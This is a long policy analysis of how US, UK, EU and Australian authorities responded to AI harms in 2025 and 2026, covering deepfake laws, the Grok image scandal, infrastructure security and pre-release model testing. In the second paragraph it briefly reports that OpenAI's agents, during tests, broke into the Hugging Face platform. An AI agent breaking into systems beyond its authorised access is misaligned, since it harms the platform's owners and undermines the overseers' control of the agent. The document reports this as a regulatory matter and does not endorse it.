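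Few attorneys general have staff who can judge whether a safeguard works. Zweifel-Keegan describes the evidence in the October complaints, such as chat logs and whistleblowers' accounts, as limited and mostly shared. Florida hired a private law firm, Keller Postman (2026). States often pay such firms a share of the money recovered, which lets a small office take on a large company but favours cases with large damages.

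State attorneys general need technical experts as well as lawyers. In August 2026, according to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of 15 states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led its agents to break into the AI platform Hugging Face. The states wanted the tests stopped until OpenAI could show that it would run them in a "controlled and responsible way". They would need technical expertise to judge whether OpenAI had shown this, and so will California, which sued in November over the break-in. The states could share a technical team. They already shared a specialist lawyer from their national association in the Character.AI bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

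## 2025 to 2026: sexual deepfakes, harassment and the Grok case

For sexual deepfakes, unlike fraud, Congress decided which federal bodies should act. Under the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, the Justice Department prosecutes people who publish intimate images without consent, and the FTC makes platforms remove the images. In December 2025, before the platform rules had taken effect, users of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began producing millions of sexualised images of real people.

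### What the Take It Down Act covers

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person in the image is a minor. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, says in its notice, *Reminder*, that the ban covers both authentic images and "digital forgeries", which people make or alter with AI or other software. The ban took effect as soon as Trump signed the Act.

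Platforms had another year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have had to give people a way to request an image's removal, and to take down the image and any identical copies they know of within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC treats a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The agency can also seek civil penalties for a first violation. The duty extends to non-profit organisations, most of which are outside the FTC's usual authority, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*.

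Violations should be easy to prove. FTC staff can check a website for the required notice. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* adds that one complaint is enough if it shows that an image stayed up after a valid request.

But the Act has large gaps. A man who uses an app to make a fake nude of a colleague from her photograph, and keeps it to himself, does not break the Act, although older federal laws could apply if the person pictured were a child. The company that made the app has no duties under the Act unless it also hosts users' posts. An image must show nudity or sexual conduct to count as intimate, so the Act does not cover a fake picture of the colleague in a bikini, even if he posts it.

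### Free speech and the 48-hour rule

Most critics accepted the criminal ban but objected to the removal rule. They included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which helps victims of image abuse. They feared that people would use the rule to remove lawful material, such as news photographs or legal pornography, and that platforms would not have time to check. Trump added to these fears in March 2025 when he told Congress that he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

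ZwillGen explains that a platform that follows the process is protected from claims over removing an image, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Platforms therefore risk a penalty for leaving an image up but very little for taking it down, which supports the critics' argument.

Supporters reply that the person depicted, or someone acting for them, has to sign the request, identify the image and state in good faith that it was published without consent. The definition of an intimate image also excludes most political satire. Speed matters too, because an image can spread to hundreds of sites while a platform investigates.

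Supporters also compare the rule to copyright law, which has required platforms to remove material on request since 1998. The comparison is of limited help because the Take It Down Act lacks two protections in copyright law, which lets the person who posted the material contest its removal and punishes people who knowingly make false claims. Congress could add both protections without giving platforms more time, which would address much of the objection.

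### The first conviction and the first warnings

The first conviction came on April 9, 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* describes the defendant as an Ohio man who used AI to create and distribute intimate images of adults and minors. He pleaded guilty, so the case did not test the law against a free speech defence.

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal rule on the first day it could and opened a website for complaints about platforms. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already written to companies about their duties. The day after enforcement began, Newsroom America reported that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the FTC told platforms that it was already investigating violations.

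The FTC appears not to have sued any platform under the Act by early December. This is weak evidence of reluctance, because the rule was less than seven months old and FTC investigations often take longer than that. The agency had been hiring people to enforce the Act, according to Reed Smith, even as it planned to shrink overall.

In October the FTC acted on a related harm by suing Digital Forensics, a company that charged victims of sexual blackmail for help, and a court temporarily halted the business. The FTC (2026) alleged that the company had misled victims into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. The agency could bring this as an ordinary deception case, without a new law.

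### How many images did Grok make?

xAI gave all users of Grok the ability to generate and edit images in December 2025, according to a lawsuit that Virginia later filed. A user of X, Musk's social media platform, could reply to a woman's photograph with a request to undress her, and Grok would post the result where everyone could see it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times used a narrower definition and estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Both numbers are extrapolations, and neither measures how many of the images depicted real people who had not consented.

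The figure for children is often overstated. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The original figure was an estimate, not a minimum, based on about 100 images in a sample of 20,000. Some of those images may have been legal, because the group counted people in swimwear as sexualised. But even a tenth of the estimate would mean 2,300 such images in less than two weeks, easily enough to justify an urgent investigation.

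Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. Virginia's lawsuit quotes published instructions in which xAI told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and that the word "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor.

### Eight responses

At least eight sets of public bodies had some power over what happened. All the dates in this table are in 2026.

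| Public body | Law | What it did | Known result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online Safety Act | Contacted X on January 5, opened an investigation on January 12 | Undecided |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator | Data protection law | Contacted X and xAI on January 7, opened investigations on February 3 | No published decision |
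| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened an investigation on January 26 | Undecided |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | EU data protection law | Notified X of an inquiry on February 16 | No published decision |
| eSafety Commissioner, Australia | Online Safety Act 2021 | Questioned X in early January | No known penalty |
| California attorney general | State laws on deepfakes and child abuse images | Opened an investigation on January 14, demanded two days later that xAI stop | No known penalty |
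| Virginia and Oregon attorneys general | Consumer protection laws | Sued on November 23 | Cases pending |
| FTC and Justice Department | Section 5, laws on child abuse images, Take It Down Act | No known formal step against xAI | None |

X acted long before any of these bodies reached a decision. It first limited the image tool to paying users, then changed course under pressure from European regulators, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. On January 15, ten days after first contacting X, Ofcom (2026) reported that X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Malaysia and Indonesia had also announced temporary bans on Grok, so it is hard to say whose pressure mattered most.

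The change did not solve the problem. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images of people even when the user said the people pictured had not consented. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). A regulator can get a quick promise with a phone call, but it needs legal powers and staff to check whether the company has kept it. Ofcom did some of this checking in February and March, when its researchers tested X and Grok from accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions.

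### Britain: the same image, inside and outside the law

Ofcom moved fastest, but the Online Safety Act soon limited what it could do. The Act covers services on which users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. If Grok posts a fake nude of a woman on X, other users can see it, so X has to assess the risk of such images, try to prevent them and remove them quickly. Those duties do not apply if someone makes the same picture in the separate Grok app and does not share it.

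Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone app, only whether the app had proper age checks for pornography. It had faced the same limit in November 2025, when it fined the operator of a nudification site £50,000 for not having age checks.

The ICO has a better claim to regulate the app. Data protection law applies whenever a company uses someone's personal data, including a photograph, whether or not anyone shares the result. The ICO (2026) is investigating both X and xAI, and its inquiry includes how xAI developed Grok. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *X marks the spot*, calls this arguably the more straightforward route. But the ICO took almost four weeks to open its investigations after first contacting the companies (RPC, *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI*, 2026), while Ofcom took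 one week. The two regulators have stayed in close contact and do not seem to have fought over the case.

Police could not yet charge users just for creating the images. In June 2025 Parliament had passed a law making it an offence to create or request an intimate image of an adult without consent, but ministers did not bring it into force until February 6, 2026, according to SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026). The law closed a gap that remains in the American Act, but it took effect several weeks too late to cover the worst of the Grok images.

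In October Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. It had found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X, and X had fixed the problem. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that if the regulator finds a violation, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. Ofcom had not issued one by early December. It could eventually fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it could also ask a court to block the site in Britain.

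Some victims have gone to court without waiting for regulators. In July the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). If she wins, the court will impose a duty on xAI that Ofcom could not impose.

### The European Commission had asked for the reports

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and again before they introduce a feature likely to change those risks substantially. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok, according to its press release *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

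Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, although it was already part of the platform. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that a platform should not be able to leave an integrated service out of its assessment. The reports were available to the Commission, so it could have asked about the omission before anyone was hurt. It would have had less reason to ask about image editing, since most users got that feature only in December 2025.

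The Commission's investigation is slow for someone whose picture is online, but its only completed case against X took two years. That case ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine over other matters, including the design of the platform's blue checkmarks. X has challenged the fine, and in September the US Justice Department asked to support X in court, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A decision against Grok would probably meet the same opposition.

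X has its European base in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) has opened a separate inquiry into how Grok used Europeans' personal data, including children's.

### Australia: a remedy for people who complain

Australia's eSafety Commissioner comes closest to being a single body responsible for image abuse. The Commissioner takes complaints from victims, can order a platform to remove an intimate image within 24 hours, and can seek penalties against the person who posted it. In September 2025, a court ordered a man to pay A$343,500 in a case she had brought over deepfakes of prominent women.

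This system did less against Grok. In January the commissioner's office said reports about the chatbot had risen but were still few, and asked X about its safeguards. Many people presumably did not know a stranger had made a picture of them. A complaint service can help a victim within a day, but it will miss most of the harm when one tool produces millions of images in less than two weeks.

### American states sued and federal agencies did not

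California acted within weeks of the first images, but the first known state lawsuits came ten months after the uproar. Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies on November 23, including xAI, by then a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence. The states argue that the companies removed normal safeguards to attract users and misled the public about the protections they had. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

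The company says such images have no place on its services, that it adjusts its safeguards as abusers change tactics, and that users who make the images should be prosecuted. It has sued at least three users. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued the company, and say abusers turned school photographs of one of them into sexual images (Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). Clubic reported that SpaceX told investors its legal risks from Grok exceeded €460 million.

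Federal agencies had some of the same powers. The FTC could use Section 5 to bring Virginia's claim that the companies misrepresented their safeguards. It had used its consumer protection powers for a similar purpose in September 2025, when it settled with Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, for doing little to block child sexual abuse material. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) objected that the settlement could help criminals. If the government makes a company search its users' files, a defendant may argue that the search needed a warrant and that prosecutors cannot use what it found. This is a reason to write such orders carefully, but a lawsuit over false advertising would not raise the problem.

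The Justice Department could also prosecute people who used Grok to make sexually explicit images of real children, whether or not they published them. It may have done so without mentioning the chatbot. But its best-known involvement with xAI over undressing tools was in Minnesota, where it sided with the company against the state.

The federal government therefore failed mainly by not using laws it already had, at least for explicit images of children and misleading statements about safety. The law also had gaps in protecting adults. The Take It Down Act's removal rule did not apply until May, the Act does not require developers to build safeguards, and many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear rather than nude.

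### Banning the tools

Unlike xAI's Grok, most undressing tools are small websites whose operators may be hard to identify. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024 under California's unfair competition law, which shows that a local office can act without a law on AI. But suing websites one at a time is slow, and an operator can open another site under a new name.

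Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned the sale or use of AI systems to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. According to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), the ban covers both apps built for this purpose and other systems that lack reasonable safeguards, if such images are a foreseeable and easily repeated result of using them. A general chatbot such as Grok could therefore fall under the ban.

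This test is stricter than the one the FTC adopted when it cancelled the Rytr order, because it does not depend on what the company knew about its customers.

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their services, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. These companies are much easier to find than the people who run the apps.

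The ban had little visible effect on its first day. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. He and a colleague uploaded a realistic AI-generated photograph to ten sites. None refused it because of its content, eight began generating a nude version without payment, and six showed the result for free.

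The test does not quite prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people and the woman in the photograph did not exist. The researchers could not ethically use a photograph of a real woman without her consent, and with her consent the image would have been legal. They suggest that regulators either inspect how the sites process photographs or create a legal way to test the sites with images donated by volunteers. Most sites asked users only to tick a box confirming consent, which is unlikely to count as a reasonable safeguard.

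Minnesota has the strongest comparable law in the United States, and xAI is still challenging it on free speech grounds. Masnick, a technology writer who thinks people should shun such apps, calls the law badly drafted and far too broad. An American ban is more likely to survive a court challenge if it protects identifiable people and requires reasonable safeguards, as the EU's does, and clearly exempts art, medicine and images people make of themselves. Even then, a court might object to punishing someone for an image that nobody else sees.

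Britain has focused on stopping the images from spreading. In September, Ofcom (2026) told companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### Chatbots and the stalking laws

People also use AI to harass others without making any images. The federal stalking statute covers anyone who repeatedly uses the internet to harass or intimidate someone and causes serious emotional distress or a reasonable fear of death or injury. The statute applies even if the harasser did not write the messages himself.

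In one of the clearest cases, in Massachusetts, a man who had stalked a university professor for years gave her home address and other personal details to chatbots on two companion services. He set them up to pose as her and invite strangers to her home for sex. In early 2025 he agreed to plead guilty to cyberstalking.

In the other case, prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged a man in December 2025 with stalking and threatening more than ten women in several states. They alleged that he treated ChatGPT as a therapist and that its answers encouraged him to keep posting about women despite the hostile response.

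Existing law worked well enough against the user in Massachusetts. It is much less useful against companies, because stalking requires an intent to harass that a chatbot's developer almost never has. A victim who wants a company to stop its chatbot from impersonating her has to rely on the company's own rules, a private lawsuit or a state attorney general. She can't use the Take It Down Act if the chatbot describes her only in words.

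### The local police station

Federal prosecutors take only a small share of harassment cases, so most victims depend on local police. In November 2023, someone told a state school-safety line that a pupil at a private school in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, was making nude images of his classmates. The school did not tell the police until mid-2024. That December, the authorities charged two boys over AI images of about 60 girls.

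The police there had a law to use and suspects they could identify, but they did not get early notice because the tip had gone to the school. Nobody can know how many of the images the boys would still have made if the police had heard about the first ones in 2023.

Local police also have no power to make a platform remove an image within 48 hours. The victim or her representative has to ask the platform, and the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells people to report the platform to the agency if it doesn't act. An officer who knows this can help a victim on the day she complains, even if the investigation takes months. But the police need records from the platform, and often from the app's developer, to identify an anonymous user. A small department may be able to get them from a large American company, but it has little chance of getting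 them from a website whose owner is abroad and has given a false name.

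## 2024 to 2026: critical infrastructure and the dispute over who tests powerful models

Local police can do little about a hacker abroad who shuts down the town's water plant. The federal government divides the work of protecting critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, health care and dams. Each sector has a lead agency that assesses risks, passes on warnings and helps after an attack. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the lead agencies and leads eight of the sectors itself.

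Congress wrote the lead agencies' duties into law in 2021, but those duties do not include regulating companies. An agency can give orders to companies in its sector only if another statute allows it, and some lead agencies have very little such power.

### A hospital, a water utility and a bank

Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to find an unknown flaw in popular remote-login software and, within a week, has broken into a hospital, a water utility and a bank.

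The FBI would look for the criminals, who have broken the CFAA whether or not they used AI. CISA would help the victims recover and warn other users of the program, but could not order any of the three to install a fix, because its binding directives apply only to civilian federal agencies. CISA regulated security at high-risk chemical plants until Congress let that programme expire in July 2023.

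| | Hospital | Water utility | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | HHS | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Treasury Department |
| Who can impose security rules | HHS | EPA, within narrow limits | Federal Reserve, Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, Office of the Comptroller of the Currency |
| Main federal duty | Protect electronic patient records | Assess risks and plan for emergencies, if it serves more than 3,300 people | Run a security programme that examiners inspect |
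| Time to tell a federal regulator | Up to 60 days, if the attack exposes the records of 500 or more patients | No general deadline | 36 hours, if the attack is serious |

The bank has the most demanding regulators. Their examiners can inspect its security before anything goes wrong, order it to fix any weaknesses they find, and examine some of the technology companies it relies on. The Treasury, its lead agency, mostly coordinates. HHS can fine a hospital that neglects its patients' data, but it focuses more on records than on how a hospital keeps treating patients when its computers are down.

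In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, two water industry groups joined them, and an appeals court put the policy on hold. The EPA withdrew it that October. The agency can still enforce a 2018 law that requires larger systems to assess their own risks and certify that they have done so. In May 2024 it reported that more than 70% of the systems it had recently inspected did not fully comply. Most water systems are too small for the law to cover, and these are the least likely to employ a security specialist.

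The same attack on the same software flaw would bring in a strong regulator at a bank, but mainly offers of help at a small water utility. AI makes the weakly regulated sectors easier to attack, though it did not cause this difference in regulation. With AI, a criminal no longer needs to be an expert to look for flaws in obscure equipment.

### Risk assessments that did not measure risk

Biden's 2023 order gave the lead agencies 90 days to assess how AI might endanger their sectors. GAO audited the results in December 2024. All the agencies had submitted assessments describing how companies in their sectors might use AI. But none had fully measured the risks, which requires estimating both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, so the agencies had no good way to decide which dangers to address first.

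GAO blamed the short deadline and, mainly, the Department of Homeland Security's instructions, which left out some of what a risk assessment needs. The department agreed to improve the instructions. A month later Trump revoked Biden's order, which ended the requirement to repeat the assessments every year. The original assessments are more than two years older than the models that now worry officials most.

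CISA also knows less about cyberattacks than it was supposed to by now. In 2022 Congress passed a law to make infrastructure companies report serious attacks to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These requirements don't apply until CISA's detailed rule takes effect. The version CISA proposed in April 2024 would cover more than 300,000 organisations, including many hospitals and the larger water systems. Companies complained that it was too broad and duplicated reports they already had to make. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. Until the rule takes effect, companies that no other reporting law covers don't have to report attacks.

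Even a finished rule would give CISA only part of the information about an attack. The hospital knows what the attackers damaged but probably not whether they used AI. The model's developer may have the attackers' whole conversation with the model, but California's law on AI incidents sends the developer's reports to a state emergency office, and only if the incident is serious enough.

### What counts as an AI incident

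The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan told NIST, including CAISI, to help include AI in the standard procedures for responding to cyberattacks. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a slide deck for a workshop on May 14, 2026, proposed two categories of AI incidents. The first is an attack on an AI system, such as stealing a model or feeding it corrupted data. The second is harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction, from helping someone make a biological weapon to giving wrong answers in a power plant's control room.

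NIST planned to update its existing cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly on national security and public safety. Both the guidance and the recommendations would be advisory.

The attack on the hospital falls into the second category, since the criminals misused a model that was working normally. One of the slides covers whether such incidents differ from others. For the hospital's own technicians they mostly don't, because the technicians have to isolate machines and restore backups in either case. The main difference is that somebody should also call the model's developer, a step the usual emergency plans don't include. The developer can close the attackers' account and may be able to see whom they planned to attack next.

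### A seventeenth sector?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that campaigns for DNA screening, wants the government to make AI a separate critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes the group's August report, which proposes a sector covering the most capable models, their developers, data centres and chips. The group argues that so many other sectors now depend on a handful of models that one successful attack could spread through several sectors. Jessica Maksimov, one of the report's two authors, chose CISA because it already works across departments and leads eight sectors.

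Companies in a recognised sector can get free federal help, such as security software, threat intelligence and support after an attack. AI developers could benefit from this help, since their models are valuable to foreign spies and their data centres are vulnerable to attack. Iranian drones have attacked Amazon data centres.

But the proposal would mainly protect AI companies from other people. It would give CISA no power over a developer whose model helped someone attack a hospital. It would also add work to an agency that has lost a third of its staff. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that the most advanced models would eventually count as critical infrastructure, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. Using that sector seems easier, because CISA already leads it. Hayden also predicted that trying to name a lead agency for AI security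 would start a turf war.

### Mythos finds the flaws

The dispute over who should test models had begun in the spring. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, the flaw-finding model that CISA could not test, and decided it was too dangerous to release publicly. The company shared the model with about 50 organisations so that they could repair their systems. The White House opposed a plan to add another 70.

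No law specified who in the government should deal with such a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* repeats Politico's list of officials who took part in the first discussions. The list includes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, and the official who runs export controls.

Several bodies then had plans for testing. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that Cairncross's office, part of the White House, was discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The next day, May 5, CAISI published the notice of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but the White House soon had CAISI delete it.

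CAISI had the strongest record of the candidates and already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers gave it versions with weaker safeguards so it could see what the models could do. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report from May that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models.

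### The June order

President Trump settled part of the argument on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, 60 days to jointly create a classified set of tests of how well a model can hack. By the same deadline, they also had to set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners.

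The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The Commerce Department is not on that list and only advises, through NIST, on the design of the system. The order does not name CAISI.

The order also gave out several tasks closer to the hospital and the water utility:

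- The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies find software flaws, agree who is checking what, and distribute the repairs.
- CISA had to issue directives to protect civilian agencies and help others get defensive tools. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and allows for giving them access to the most capable models where appropriate.
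- The attorney general had to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse is odd, because warning companies about software flaws is one of CISA's main jobs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's standing with industry may explain the choice. He does not oversee AI testing, but a source told Axios that private companies and infrastructure operators trusted him (*Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). That trust may help in an emergency, but it is personal to Bessent and may not extend to his successor.

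Some critics doubted that the system was really voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that a developer could decline to hand over a model but not the label, which the NSA would apply using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order lets the government share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers may not learn why a model received the label.

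The label has no formal consequences. The order rules out using it as the basis for compulsory licensing, and Just Security pointed out that Trump had not cited any statute that would allow a licensing system. But ten days after he signed the order, the government stopped a model by other means.

### Eighteen days of export control

By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with additional safeguards. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the case by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The company presumably could not reliably tell which customers were American.

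The government was worried about "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic answered that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Amazon had taken safety concerns about Anthropic's models to Bessent, rather than to CAISI or CISA.

Commerce did not publish its order, so outside lawyers had to infer its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that Act, the department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials often do this to stop sales of chips or chipmaking machines to particular buyers in China. HEAL Security, a cybersecurity site, cites two provisions, one on emerging technologies and one on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence.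 The details remain uncertain, but both accounts describe the order as the first use of such powers to cut off all foreigners, including those living in the United States, from a commercial AI model.

The department withdrew the order on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it had re-evaluated the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands, after a review that Anthropic took part in, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

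Export control is useful in an emergency because it is fast and binds the company, unlike almost everything else the government can do to an AI developer. If criminals were about to use a model to shut down hospitals, 60 days of consultation would be too slow. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

But Congress designed the power to keep technology away from foreign adversaries, and a jailbreak works equally well for an American. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital's security team in Leeds lost access. The control also worked badly for the government. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

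Because of the exemption for freely downloadable software, the power is also weakest for models whose weights are already public, which would be the most difficult to withdraw. It suits models that run on their developers' own computers much better.

A company has few ways to challenge such an order, because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of agencies' actions. Because the letter is secret, other developers cannot tell what they must do to avoid receiving one. It was not clear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, so some people suspected retaliation. There is no public proof of that, but Commerce could have dispelled the suspicion by publishing its reasons.

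The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress replace this improvisation with a statute that would also bind future administrations. That would be better than stretching export law further, because a law written for the purpose could allow a short emergency suspension based on what a model can do and require the government to defend the suspension before a judge.

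### How review has worked since

On June 26, before the voluntary system was ready, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. It said the government had asked it to do so. The administration cleared a wider release in early July.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the technology industry, had already reached the same conclusion about licensing in *What Should Be Done* (June 2026). Their agreement matters because their politics are so different. The Center's paper also calls the export order a stark contradiction of the June 2 order. That is less convincing as a point of law, because Trump had promised only that the section on testing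 would not authorise compulsory licensing, and Commerce used a different power. In practice, though, a developer deciding whether to volunteer will take both orders into account.

Calling this a licensing system still overstates what is publicly known. A licensing system has an application, criteria and a right of appeal, whereas here one company received an order and another agreed to a request. Companies might prefer a real licence, since they would at least know the rules.

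The agencies finished their framework by early August, but the White House decided not to publish it. Officials went over the details with selected companies on August 4. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) said that everyone else, including researchers and allied governments, had to guess. It was unclear who would count as a trusted partner or whether any foreign government could.

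Classifying the tests themselves makes sense, because a detailed list of what a model can break into would help attackers. But the public could safely know how long a review takes, who decides and how a company can object. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that groups from the left and the right asked in September for the framework to be published, and that most developers of open-source models had not seen it. Large companies that have read the rules can plan their releases around them, which gives them an advantage over smaller competitors that have not. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

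The White House told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A check before release would matter most for these models, since nobody can recall them afterwards. The June order also covers only hacking, so tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological virus still depend on CAISI's agreements.

On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to the leading developers. He did not say whether any of them had handed over an unreleased model under the programme, and Defense One concluded that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating. Nobody outside the process can therefore tell how many models the review has covered or whether it has made any of them safer.

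The government seems to have moved faster on repairing software. In August the White House launched Gold Eagle, an effort to coordinate cyber defence and use AI to find vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web. Gold Eagle resembles the clearinghouse in the June order. It may be more useful to a water utility than the testing programme, if somebody helps the utility install the repairs.

### CAISI, the NSA or the White House

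Much of the industry wants CAISI to do the testing. CAISI has the agreements and the experience, and some officials told Gold that no other agency is properly staffed for the work. It can also test for dangers other than hacking. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave her the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might reveal it, which only a government can check properly.

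The objection to CAISI is that it is tiny and weak. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after roughly three months (The Next Web, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Transformer adds that Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law, so a larger budget might not give it the authority to carry them out. Since May, officials have ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test results, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, questioned the White House about the order in a letter on June 26 (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI was still not publishing the research in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A statute could have protected CAISI's right to publish, and infrastructure companies would have learned from its reports what attackers could now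 do.

The NSA has secret information that CAISI lacks, such as which flaws foreign hackers are exploiting and how well military networks are protected, and it can use this to build tests. It was already experimenting with Mythos in August to probe American defences and to judge how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

That experiment also shows a problem with making the NSA the examiner. The agency breaks into foreign computers, so a model that finds unknown flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. An agency that wants to use a model as soon as possible is not the most impartial judge of whether the model is safe to release. The NSA may also hesitate to tell a software company about a flaw it would like to exploit. Officials who prefer CAISI warn that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would make it harder to work with developers,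 who employ many people without security clearances.

These problems look manageable if the NSA runs the classified part of the tests and someone else decides what happens as a result. But the June order also gives that decision to the NSA's director.

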